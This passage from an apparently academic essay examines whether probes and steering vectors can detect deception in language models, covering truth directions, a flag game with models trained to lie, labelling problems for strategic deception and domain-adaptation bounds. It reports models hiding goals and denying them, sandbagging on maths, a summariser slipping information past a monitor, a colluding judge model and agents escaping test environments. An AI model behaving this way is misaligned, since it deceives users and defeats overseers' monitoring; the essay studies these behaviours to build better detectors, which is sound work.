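A probe tests the first condition. Harding proposes testing the second by removing the information from the activation, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. A further intervention corrects a mistaken activation. If changing BERT's internal representation of "waltzes" from verb to noun made it accept the sentence, this would support the researcher's explanation.

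Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition. She includes misrepresentation because researchers often want to explain why a model fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out because representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the misrepresentation condition redundant for truth, since a model that can mark statements as true can also mark a false one that way. For example, a model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia would mark that statement as true.

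### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards apply specifically to belief, and a model can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Researchers can check this only on settled questions, so they can't use "humans have free will" or most forecasts. On settled questions, truth is often confounded with other properties.

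Coherence requires the beliefs a probe decodes to be consistent with each other. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score, and a probe that works on two sentences separately should also work when "and" joins them. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a probe should not score both as true. Truth probes that failed on negated statements failed a test of coherence.

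Transfer tests measure uniformity, the standard that one way of decoding must work across subjects. If a researcher has to refit a cities probe before it works on numbers, there are two decoding schemes. Uniformity matters to an auditor because it would let a probe read the model's beliefs on questions that nobody can label.

Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it depends partly on the methods researchers have. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically complex sentences work better at later layers. If researchers could predict the right layer for each sentence, a method that used those predictions might work across many subjects even if no single probe did. A linear probe could therefore fail to transfer because of the limits of linear probes.

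A model uses a representation only if it relies on it, as a person relies on a belief, to work out what to output. Suppose it is raining and a model recommends taking an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. A researcher shifts the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the belief.

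Such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammar. If a researcher changes "People" from plural to singular inside a model, the next word should change from "are" to "is". But true beliefs are as useful for deceiving as for informing, so we can't predict how changing a belief will affect a model's output without knowing the model's goal.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They use refusal as an example:

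| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them here affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the model's refusal mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
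| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. What change would have made it refuse? | This change would have produced a refusal in this run | Whether it would do so for other prompts |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. An earlier layer might contain something that affects both refusal and the activations the probe reads. The two would then be correlated even if changing those activations had no effect on refusal. Testing the probe on more data sets would not reveal this, because every such test is at the level of association.

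Researchers can test a counterfactual claim by running the same prompt again with a different activation. They also have to specify what stays fixed, because a change at one layer can alter everything the model computes afterwards.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent had wording that could suggest a higher level than the method supported. In 12.4 per cent the gap was two levels, as when a paper uses a probe and reports that the model "encodes" a property. The overall share fell to 47.0 per cent when they ignored conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

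Many researchers say "encodes" when they only mean "can be decoded from". Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings were right. Language models did most of the classification. Seven of them rated every claim, with only moderate agreement on the size of the gap (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### Spraying electrons

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that manipulating something is better evidence that it exists than any success at prediction. In *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1997, first published in 1982), he argues that experimental physics provides the strongest case for realism, because physicists regularly manipulate things they can't observe in order to study something else.

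*Reference, Success and Entity Realism* (Sankey, 2012) retells Hacking's best-known example, a search for free quarks. The physicists charged a tiny droplet of niobium, then gradually altered the charge by spraying the droplet with electrons or positrons, watching for a change that would reveal a quark. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". He meant the electrons and positrons, which the physicists used as tools, not the quarks they were looking for.

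This argument doesn't require any theory of electrons to be true. Physicists use incompatible models of the electron for different purposes, and Hacking thinks they can believe in electrons without believing any of the models. Musgrave objects that this is like believing in hobgoblins without believing anything about what hobgoblins do. But Hacking thinks experimenters know a lot about how electrons behave, even if no full theory of them is true.

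Steering resembles spraying, but Hacking's argument doesn't carry over directly. Nobody can spray a droplet with particles that don't exist, but a researcher can add any list of numbers to an activation, even a random one. Being able to push activations along an "honesty direction" is therefore no evidence that the model has an honesty variable. To meet Hacking's standard, researchers would need to know what the direction does well enough to use it as a tool. For example, they might add it to a coding agent's activations and learn from its new report which failed tests it had concealed.

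### Steering towards the truth

Ying and colleagues tested whether their general and domain-specific truth directions affect what a model says. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured how strongly the model favoured the correct answer:

difference = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

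At layer 15, adding a domain-specific direction raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 per cent. Adding the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07 and the ratio by about 7 per cent.

These effects were small, and mostly on the model's confidence rather than its preferred answer. Steering did almost nothing where the model initially favoured the wrong answer, and the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11 where it was most confident in the correct one. The directions that helped did so by making the wrong answer less likely, not the correct one more likely.

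This is a problem for realists, because the general direction is the best candidate for a single truth variable, and it pushed the model slightly the wrong way. The general direction may be a mixture of specific directions, only some of which the model uses. The result may also be due to the test, which used only factual questions, while the general direction was fitted partly on sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm on these questions. The general direction might still affect whether a model gives in to a user who is wrong.

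### The better reader was the weaker lever

Jayabahu found a larger mismatch in the flag game, where the model is supposed to tell allies the truth and lie to rivals. In late layers, a probe fitted on both ally and rival trials read the flag perfectly, while one fitted only on ally trials often ranked rival trials backwards. Jayabahu added each probe's direction to the activation from which the model produces its answer, then counted how often the model told rivals the truth. The doses below give the size of the added vector as a multiple of the median activation size at that layer.

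In the Gemma model trained by reward to deceive, steering along the mixed direction at doses up to 1.35 made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Steering had more effect on a Gemma model that had only been told to deceive. Without steering, that model told rivals the truth on 41.9 per cent of trials where the flag was 1. At layer 32, steering along the mixed direction produced rates from 36.5 to 52.4 per cent, and steering along the ally-fitted direction produced rates from 16.1 to 92.9 per cent.

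The table shows how many percentage points higher the rate was after a forward push than after a backward push of the same size, on trials where the flag was 1.

| Model and layer | Dose | Mixed direction | Ally-fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma told to deceive, layer 32 | 0.34 | +12.5 | +45.2 |
| Gemma told to deceive, layer 24 | 0.46 | +42.7 | +98.4 |
| Qwen trained to deceive, layer 32 | 0.27 | 0.0 | +3.6 |
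| Gemma inferring the flag, layer 32 | 0.35 | −0.4 | +3.7 |

(Jayabahu's records don't settle which version of Gemma produced the last row.)

Qwen2.5-14B is a partial exception. At a dose of 2.18, larger than any tried on Gemma, the mixed direction raised Qwen's rate of truthful answers to 56.9 per cent on trials where the flag was 1. So the mixed direction can affect behaviour even in a model trained to deceive. But at half that dose it had no effect, while the ally-fitted direction raised the rate to 100 per cent.

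The contrast also depends on the layer. In the Gemma model told to deceive, the two directions are almost the same at layers 8 and 16 and have similar effects. They differ most at layer 40, but neither has much effect there, perhaps because only two layers remain.

### Why reading and steering can come apart

A toy model shows how the best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for steering. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the model uses it to choose its answer. The second is +3 for true statements and −3 for false ones, but no later computation uses it. Each entry also has random noise with standard deviation 1.

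A difference-of-means probe weights the two entries in the ratio 1 to 3 and has an AUROC of almost exactly 1. A probe that reads only the first entry has an AUROC of 0.92. But only the first entry affects the model's answer. Pushing the activation one unit along the difference-of-means direction raises that entry by 1/√10, or about 0.32. The same push along the other probe's direction raises it by 1, so it affects the answer about three times as strongly.

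The mixed probe in Gemma may similarly be reading a leftover copy of the flag from the prompt. Jayabahu's results don't show whether it is.

### What steering can and cannot show

Successful steering shows that the direction gives some control over behaviour under the tested conditions, which Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. But the direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work just as well, and steering may act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They think the evidence would be better if the same direction had the expected effect in different settings and fit with what we know about the model's other computations.

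Jayabahu's experiments are also limited because each one applied the same push on every trial. If a push makes the model answer 1 more often, its answers to rivals become more truthful when the flag is 1 and less truthful when the flag is 0. When Gemma had to infer the flag, pushing along the ally-fitted direction changed the two truthfulness rates in this way, raising one and lowering the other. We would expect this whether the direction favoured one answer or the model used it as a record of the flag's value.

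Jayabahu steered only on rival trials. Steering on ally trials as well could help separate these possibilities. Suppose the researcher pushes a direction towards 1. If the model uses the direction as the flag's value and then chooses whether to lie, it should answer 1 to allies and 0 to rivals. If the direction only favours the answer 1, the model should answer 1 to both.

A failure to steer doesn't show that the model ignores the information. The researcher may have steered at the wrong layer or too weakly, or the model may have other copies of the information. Those copies can also remain after a direction is removed. When Jayabahu removed one direction from Gemma's activations at layer 32, the model answered allies as before, but a new probe still recovered the flag perfectly. Removing four directions reduced the new probe's AUROC to 0.591, still slightly above the 0.576 that shuffled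 labels could produce. Harding's test of use requires removing the information, and this removal was incomplete, so the unchanged answers are weak evidence about whether the model uses the flag.

Replacing the whole activation flipped the model's answers every time, so the model must use something in it. But the swap also changed the information about the user's role and the intended answer, so it doesn't show which information the model uses.

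### Smoke and fire

An auditor might reply that a monitor doesn't need to read anything the model uses. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind? (2024)* describes a long tradition of explaining representation in terms of information, as when smoke carries information about fire. Clearing away the smoke won't put out the fire, but a smoke detector is still useful. Similarly, a by-product of lying could reveal lies even if steering along it had no effect. Ying and colleagues suggest that general truth directions may be good enough for monitoring even though they are poor for steering.

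This is a good reason not to discard a probe only because steering failed. But the auditor also needs to know when the by-product will appear, and it could stop being a reliable sign in several ways.

A model may lie without producing the by-product that a probe reads. Suppose that in a new setting, the toy model's second entry is +3 or −3 at random, regardless of truth. The better probe's AUROC then falls from almost 1 to about 0.59. The probe that reads only the first entry stays at 0.92, because the model still uses that entry to choose its answers.

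Things other than lying can also produce the by-product that a lie-detection probe picks up. For example, if the probe detects traces of an instruction to deceive, it may raise an alarm when a coding agent reads such an instruction in a file and ignores it.

If a model's answers depend on a variable, further training that removed the variable would probably make those answers worse, unless the model learned a substitute. But if the variable is only a by-product, training could remove it without making the answers worse. An update might therefore stop the probe from working without changing the model's behaviour in any way the auditor would notice.

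A variable the model uses is safer in these respects, but it could also fail, because the model might not use it in every setting.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Calling a concept real can mean that it can be decoded, that one variable carries it across settings, or that the model uses that variable. The evidence bears on these claims differently:

| Evidence | Can be decoded | One variable across settings | Model uses it |
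|---|---|---|---|
| Success on held-out data | Yes | No | No |
| Success after refitting in each setting | Yes, in each setting | No | No |
| Success on new data without refitting | Yes | Some support, for the settings tested | No |
| Steering has the predicted effect in one setting | Not tested directly | No | Some support, in that setting |
| Steering along the same direction has the predicted effect in several settings | Not tested directly | Some support | Some support, in those settings |

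The evidence that the model represents one variable across settings also depends on ruling out cues that the settings share, and the evidence that it uses this variable depends on ruling out a simple bias towards one answer.

Successful steering in one setting doesn't show that the model uses the direction in every setting where the probe works. Suppose an honesty probe works on both role-playing and coding reports, and steering along its direction makes the model more honest in role-playing. The model might use that direction in role-playing, but in coding reports the direction might carry only a by-product of the model's computation. To find out, a researcher would have to steer the model in the coding setting too and check whether its reports became more honest, which requires some way of telling which reports are honest.

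## Can a probe be tested on the cases auditors fear most?

When a coding agent reports that its tests passed, an auditor can often check the logs, but it is harder to find out whether the agent was trying to deceive anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has the labelled examples needed to test a detector on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. For example, an agent deceives strategically if it hides a failed test because it expects the reviewer to reject its code otherwise.

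Whether an answer is strategically deceptive depends on what the model believes and wants. A transcript often isn't enough to determine that, and collecting more transcripts of the same kind doesn't help.

Wrong labels can also make the worse of two probes look better. Suppose a test set has 100 answers labelled deceptive and 100 honest answers. The model followed an instruction to play a liar in every answer labelled deceptive, but only 30 of them are strategic deception. The honest answers had no such instruction. A perfect detector of strategic deception ranks those 30 above every honest answer but can't separate the other 70 from the honest ones, so its AUROC is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A probe that detects only the instruction has an AUROC of 1.

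### Strategy or reflex

Smith and colleagues want detectors tested on deception like that of a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will think. By contrast, an opossum that plays dead misleads its predators by instinct, and a dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet only because whining has got it into the garden before. It is often unclear which kind of deception a model is engaged in.

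In one of their examples, other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got the information past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may only have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues guess it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they think it would take further investigation to know.

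One way to investigate is to change what the deceiver believes about its audience. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. An auditor could tell the coding agent that the reviewer has already read the test log. An agent that lies to get its code accepted would then have little reason to claim that every test passed, while one that has learned to end every report that way would probably still make the claim. But this takes several experiments for each behaviour, and a transfer test needs many labelled examples.

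### Deception or roleplay

AI assistants have rarely deceived people unprompted in tests, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios that encourage it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a model as lying when its response differs from its belief. In one of its prompts, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer began "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", and it assured the President that the documents were secure. MASK's rules count this as a lie, but Gemini seems to have been writing fiction, and writing a character who lies doesn't deceive the reader.

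Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts. It often named AI safety or machine-learning researchers, but rarely did so for prompts from real applications. However, the question itself may have led Gemini to treat the prompts as suspect, so its answers don't show how it interpreted the scene when responding to it.

A probe fitted on such scenes may learn to detect fiction. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes fitted on contrasting instructions often flagged harmless stories and role-playing as deceptive.

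One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* doubts that the distinction makes sense for language models. A human actor has their own personality and will drop the role in an emergency. A base model can simulate almost any character, and training it as an assistant may only make one character more likely than the rest. The commenter thinks safety depends on whether the model would drop the role if the stakes were real. That is a better question for an auditor, but the commenter admits that it is hard to test without creating a real emergency.

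*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* defines a lie as an answer that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. An answer can count as a lie even if the model is playing a flat-earther who would believe it, because users see the same false content either way. This definition gives clear labels, but they don't mark which answers are strategic deception.

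### A lie or a changed belief

Many lie labels come from contradictions between a model's neutral answers and its answers under pressure. These labels are correct only if the prompt that applies the pressure didn't change the model's belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, and stopped only when they presented convincing evidence or used prompts close to jailbreaks. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini returned to its usual identity as soon as they told it to stop roleplaying. They conclude that the plain prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was false but honest.

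Questioning a model is usually a good way to find out what it believes, but it may fail when the model is sustaining a lie, because a determined liar would also stick to its story. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

Researchers still use settings like these. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests lie detectors on a game in which a model contradicts its established description of itself, and on questions from users who state a harmful purpose. In an early version of the harmful-purpose test, since revised, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt their plan. Because the model disclosed this, it probably wasn't trying to deceive the user.

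### Five ways around the missing labels

Smith and colleagues discuss five workarounds. They think all of them are useful and none is enough.

The most promising approach is to look for statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intentions. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception, and an auditor can follow up a model's misleading report with questions that force it to either admit the truth or say something false. In the LessWrong discussion, a researcher who worked on Liars' Bench defended this approach, arguing that we can measure whether a model believes a statement for many factual statements. Anthropic's study of fine-tuned lie detectors makes a similar case for its factual lies. If a model contradicts itself under pressure and insists on its new answer when challenged, that is a problem whether or not we call it lying.

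The difficulty is that someone still has to establish what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence, and each is open to one of the doubts above:

| Evidence that the model believes a statement | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The conversation contains clear evidence for it | The model may treat the conversation as fiction |
| The model asserts it once a minimal change removes the pressure to deny it | The pressure may have changed the belief |
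| The model could only have done well in training by taking it to be true | The model may have learned a reflex |

In ordinary cases the first kind of evidence is good enough. If the log in the conversation shows two failed tests and the agent says none failed, few people would dispute the label. Labels are less helpful when an agent misleads without saying anything clearly false. The research group EleutherAI describes such behavior as harder to label and to detect in long tasks. Labels can also be too narrow. In another MASK scenario, a church's assistant admits that the staff know about rodents but invents reassuring details. MASK's procedure marks the answer as honest because it checks only whether the assistant denied that the staff knew.

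Labels can also come from a model's written reasoning. When a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, there is little doubt that its answer is deceptive. Smith and colleagues think this works for current models, which mostly need written reasoning to carry out a complicated deception. But if researchers call an answer deceptive only when the plan is in writing, they will label unwritten deception as honest, and they can't tell a probe for deception from a probe for written plans. Later models may also need to write less down. In Cooney and colleagues' experiments, a judge that read the models' reasoning was the best detector of trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning.

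Researchers can fine-tune a fact or goal into a model and then train the model to deny it, but this doesn't necessarily give them control over what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. They surveyed seven families of such models and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

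Their own models do better. They tested the ones that hide a belief about the user's gender on new tasks where the belief would matter, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the trained gender in 78 per cent of these tasks, and those built on an older Qwen model in 60 per cent. A model that had only learned to deny knowing wouldn't do this. But showing that a model believes what it denies is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they can already detect in some other way.

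Even with a carefully built test model, it can be unclear which answers should be labelled as lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with users on the free tier. Their probe flagged 94 per cent of the false denials to business customers, but only 2 per cent of the denials to free users. They suggest that the character the model plays for free users may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would not have learned about Bird Labs.

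**Deception in the wild** is less artificial, and an agent's actions can also contradict its words. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 political questions that Chinese models are known to answer falsely. Their probes separated false answers from true ones with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. The models sometimes answered truthfully, which suggests they know the facts, but repeating an official position could still be a trained reflex. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that current models never deceived strategically in natural settings. Since then, as Hollinsworth and colleagues note, agents have escaped their test environments and tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object. These incidents are the best examples so far, but each needs its own investigation to rule out simpler explanations.

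The last workaround is to hope that a probe fitted on simple lies will also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out. But an auditor who wants a company to pause a deployment because of a probe's score needs evidence that the probe detects strategic lies.

### Games that need no labels

Smith and colleagues also propose a test that avoids labelling individual lies. Two equally capable players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful. But it might have learned to recognise something about the game rather than lying. In Werewolf, for example, the few players who are secretly werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a detector could succeed by recognising their role. Testing it on related games would help to rule this out.

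About 25 researchers discussed such tests at a meeting in February 2026. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), nearly all of them agreed that work on deception detectors must explain how it establishes whether a model is lying. The group working on test sets gave its highest rating to a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another team tries to catch the model. Because the first team knows the task, the contest can be scored on whether the second team finds it, rather than on what the model believed.

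### Deception without a deception variable

Even if researchers solved all these problems and had perfect labels, there might be nothing inside the model for a probe to find. This follows from the view of belief that Smith and colleagues take from Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. If we know any two of an agent's beliefs, wants and actions, we can often work out the third. We can usually guess what an animal wants (food, safety, a mate) and infer its beliefs from its actions. But we are unsure what a language model wants, and in a plain conversation its only actions are the statements whose honesty is in question.

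This account allows a system to produce its behaviour in any way. Smith and colleagues think an explicit internal representation might be enough for belief, but isn't necessary. This view is more permissive than Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, which require something internal that researchers can decode.

Their extreme example is a model that is only an enormous lookup table, with a stored response for every input. Its behaviour might count as strategic deception. But each response is stored separately, and nothing about the entries for known lies would help a classifier find the others. A monitor could still catch a lie by checking the response against a correct answer it already had, but this would not depend on the table's internals.

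Nobody could build such a table, since it would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A more realistic case is the chess program in Smith's 2024 essay, which finds its moves by search. An opponent can learn to expect certain attacks from it even if no part of the program represents them. Deception could similarly be a pattern in a model's behaviour without being a variable inside it. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, an earlier essay that Smith co-wrote, concludes only that some states may have simple internal counterparts and that we shouldn't assume all of them do.

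### FAR.AI's case for looking inside

The deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI is more hopeful. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the team accepts that a model could learn to answer "No" to "Are you misaligned?" by reflex. But a model that lies only when it won't get caught, or invents plausible excuses for suspicious behaviour, has to keep its story consistent across many situations. The team argues that this probably requires a strong internal representation of both the truth the model is hiding and its own deception.

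This answers the lookup table example well. A deceiver that can handle more situations can rely less on stored responses, so the most dangerous deception may also leave the most for a probe to detect. The argument works less well for the chess program, which handles new positions through general search.

The argument also gives more support to a representation of the hidden facts than to a representation of deception itself. To hide two failed tests, a coding agent has to keep track of the fact that they failed. An honest agent does this too, so an auditor who finds that information still has to compare it with the agent's report to detect deception. A deceptive agent may not need a separate record that it is deceiving someone. If it doesn't, probes for particular facts would be a better choice than a general deception probe, but the auditor would need to know which facts to probe for.

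Another reason FAR.AI's team prefers internal detectors is that a model that monitors another by reading its text may be too weak to understand it, or may collude with it. The team trained a model that judged transcripts accurately, except that it always called them safe when they showed the same model helping with biological weapons. A linear probe has no goals that could lead it to collude. The team also expects that ordinary training won't easily teach a model to evade probes, because the model needs its internal representations to perform well.

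In another of its demonstrations, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny this unless the user gave a password. They think it reasonable to say that the model "knows" its goal, because it can still reveal it. But the reply could also be a trained reflex triggered by the password. The team also concedes that a probe may pick out the wrong representation, and that researchers have done too little to establish when probes will work on new data.

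### Who needs the labels more?

An instrumentalist who lacks labels for strategic deception has a reason to have the probe predict something easier to label. For example, an auditor can label coding reports by whether they match the logs, without deciding what the agent believed. Cooney and colleagues call this kind of ambition the "weak hope", that a detector will be one useful tool among several even if it only picks up general misbehaviour. The "strong hope" is that detectors will support confident claims about beliefs, such as that a model has at most a 5 per cent chance of believing it has a certain goal. The weak hope needs far fewer contested labels. But an instrumentalist who wants to predict strategic deception itself has no record of success to go on, and such a record was their only reason to trust a probe.

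A realist can argue that a variable that operates in simple lies might also operate in strategic ones. But the evidence that the variable tracks lying came from labels. If those labels actually marked roleplay, the realist may have found a real variable for roleplay, and success on more roleplay data would hide the mistake. It is also possible that strategic deception has no variable of its own.

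The two views conflict over one of Cooney and colleagues' models, which deliberately does badly on maths questions in English and denies it. When Cooney and colleagues gave such models new maths problems, the models' reasoning mentioned the plan to underperform 94 per cent of the time. But Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe separated this model's false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. They argue that, when asked, the model may not believe it has the goal. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

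A realist could take this as a case where the probe was right and the label wrong. But the probe was fitted mostly on lies that contradict something earlier in the conversation, so it may work better when the text contains evidence of the lie. Without another way to find out what the model believed, the realist can't choose between these explanations. An instrumentalist would record that the probe mostly failed to pick out denials of something the model really does.

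## What justifies relying on a probe in a setting no one has tested?

Our auditor still has no labelled coding reports on which to test the honesty probe. An instrumentalist could advise using the probe on coding reports anyway because of its record in other settings. A realist could also advise this, but because they expect the model to use the same honesty variable when it writes a report as when it answers a question. A probe that reads this variable should then keep working.

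### Eight successes out of eight

Suppose researchers have tried the probe in eight new settings without refitting it, and it reached the required score in all of them. If the probe fails in a share p of settings, the chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − p)⁸. This chance is still 5 per cent when p is about 0.31. So even after a perfect record, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 31 per cent. After n successes and no failures, the bound is

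p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Sixty successes would lower the bound to about 5 per cent, while a single failure among the eight would raise it to 47 per cent. Collecting more examples within each setting makes each result more precise but doesn't change n, the number of settings.

These bounds hold only if the tested settings are a random sample of those in which the company will use the probe. Researchers usually test on existing data sets, which are mostly ones that people could label. Those data sets leave out reports on work too large for anyone to check, although the company may need the probe most for such reports. The tested settings can also be so similar, as when data sets share a template, that eight successes provide little more evidence than one.

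A company could meet the condition for some of its own uses. It might list the 200 kinds of task it gives its agent, draw 60 at random and pay people to label reports on each. If the probe passed on all 60, the company could be fairly confident that the probe fails on no more than about 5 per cent of the 200, without assuming anything about what the probe reads. But this wouldn't cover tasks the company adds next year, and the draw may include tasks whose reports nobody can label.

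Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic approach to interpretability, in which researchers choose measurable tasks as proxies for their real goals and judge methods by their results on those tasks. They argue that success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. There is an exception when the tested tasks are drawn at random from a list, because success on them then supports a prediction about the other tasks on the list, whatever explains that success. Without a random draw, the instrumentalist needs some reason to think that coding reports resemble the tested settings in the ways that matter.

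### A bound on error in a new setting

Learning theory makes this idea of resemblance more exact. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers fitted on a source of labelled examples and used on a different target. They measured error, the share of examples on which a classifier's verdict differs from the label. Leaving out a correction for limited samples, their bound is

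ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the probe, ε_S(h) is its error on the source and ε_T(h) is its error on the target. Any two linear probes at the chosen layer disagree with each other on some fraction of the source data and some fraction of the target data. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between these two fractions that any pair of probes produces. The term λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any one linear probe achieves.

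The proof is short. Let h* be the probe that achieves λ.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two probes disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement on the target is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus ½d.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement there is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

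Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ. If the probe has a source error of 2 per cent, half the divergence is 10 points and λ is 3 per cent, the target error is at most 15 per cent. If λ is 60 per cent instead, the bound is 72 per cent, which is too high to justify relying on the probe.

An auditor can estimate d from unlabelled coding reports, because it depends only on how often probes disagree with each other. But d will often be too large for the bound to be useful. A linear probe can probably tell coding reports from role-playing dialogues almost perfectly. If one probe flags every report and no dialogue, and another flags nothing, they disagree on all of the target and none of the source. Half of d is then 1, and the bound allows any error rate. The bound therefore can't assure the auditor that an honesty probe will work on the reports, though it may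 still work, since probes have transferred between data sets that are just as easy to tell apart.

Using fewer directions might help. Reducing the correction for limited samples to 5 points takes about 2.3 billion unlabelled examples from each side for linear probes on activations with 8,192 entries, but about 750,000 for probes restricted to three directions chosen in advance. The restriction might also make the divergence smaller. But with fewer directions to choose from, the best joint probe may be worse, which would raise λ.

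The auditor can't measure λ without labelled coding reports, because λ includes an error on the target. Ben-David and colleagues note that when λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both the source and the target, so fitting on the source alone can't be expected to find one that works well on the target.

The realist's claim, if true, would be a reason to expect a small λ. If the model stores honesty along one direction in both settings, with the same boundary between honest and dishonest, a probe that reads that direction will make few errors in either, so λ will be small. But λ can also be small when the model has no such general variable. In the earlier toy model with separate entries for history and arithmetic, a probe that added the two entries was perfect on both subjects, so λ was zero although the model had no general variable for truth. An instrumentalist can therefore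 assume that λ is small without believing in an honesty variable, but must still give the auditor a reason for the assumption.

For some properties, there is good reason to rely on a probe in an untested setting. A word's part of speech, for example, depends on general properties of language that stay largely the same across kinds of documents, so Ben-David and colleagues think a classifier trained on one kind has a fair chance of working on another. Nobody has shown that the way language models lie is similarly stable across settings.

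A better algorithm cannot get around the missing labels either. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered any method that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They constructed two ways of labelling the target that are both consistent with the data the method receives but differ on every target example. Any classifier the method produces has error rates under the two labellings that add up to 100 per cent, so it must be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

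A small divergence doesn't prevent this. In one of their examples, the data are points on a line, and each classifier splits the line at a single threshold. The source points lie at odd multiples of a tiny distance and are all labeled 0, while the target points lie at even multiples and are all labeled 1. The two sets are so finely interleaved that these classifiers can barely separate them, yet a classifier that labels the source correctly is wrong about nearly all of the target. A small λ isn't enough by itself either. Assuming that identical examples would get the same label in both settings doesn't help, because the two settings may have no examples in common.

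### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it, has much the same structure. Goodman introduces the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. If every emerald examined so far is green, then every one of them is also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after t.

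Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words a language treats as basic, so the mention of a time in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to dismiss it. If a language's basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t, and otherwise green), its speakers would have to mention t to define "green".

We can redescribe a probe's record in the same way. If high scores went with dishonesty in eight settings, they also went with the property of being either dishonest in one of those eight settings or honest in any other. Both descriptions fit the record, but they lead to opposite predictions about coding reports, which were not among the eight.

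That property is contrived, but an ordinary property can also fit the same data as the intended concept. One of Jayabahu's probes, for example, read which of two quantities was larger instead of the flag. Like "grue", that property fitted the data only until the rule changed.

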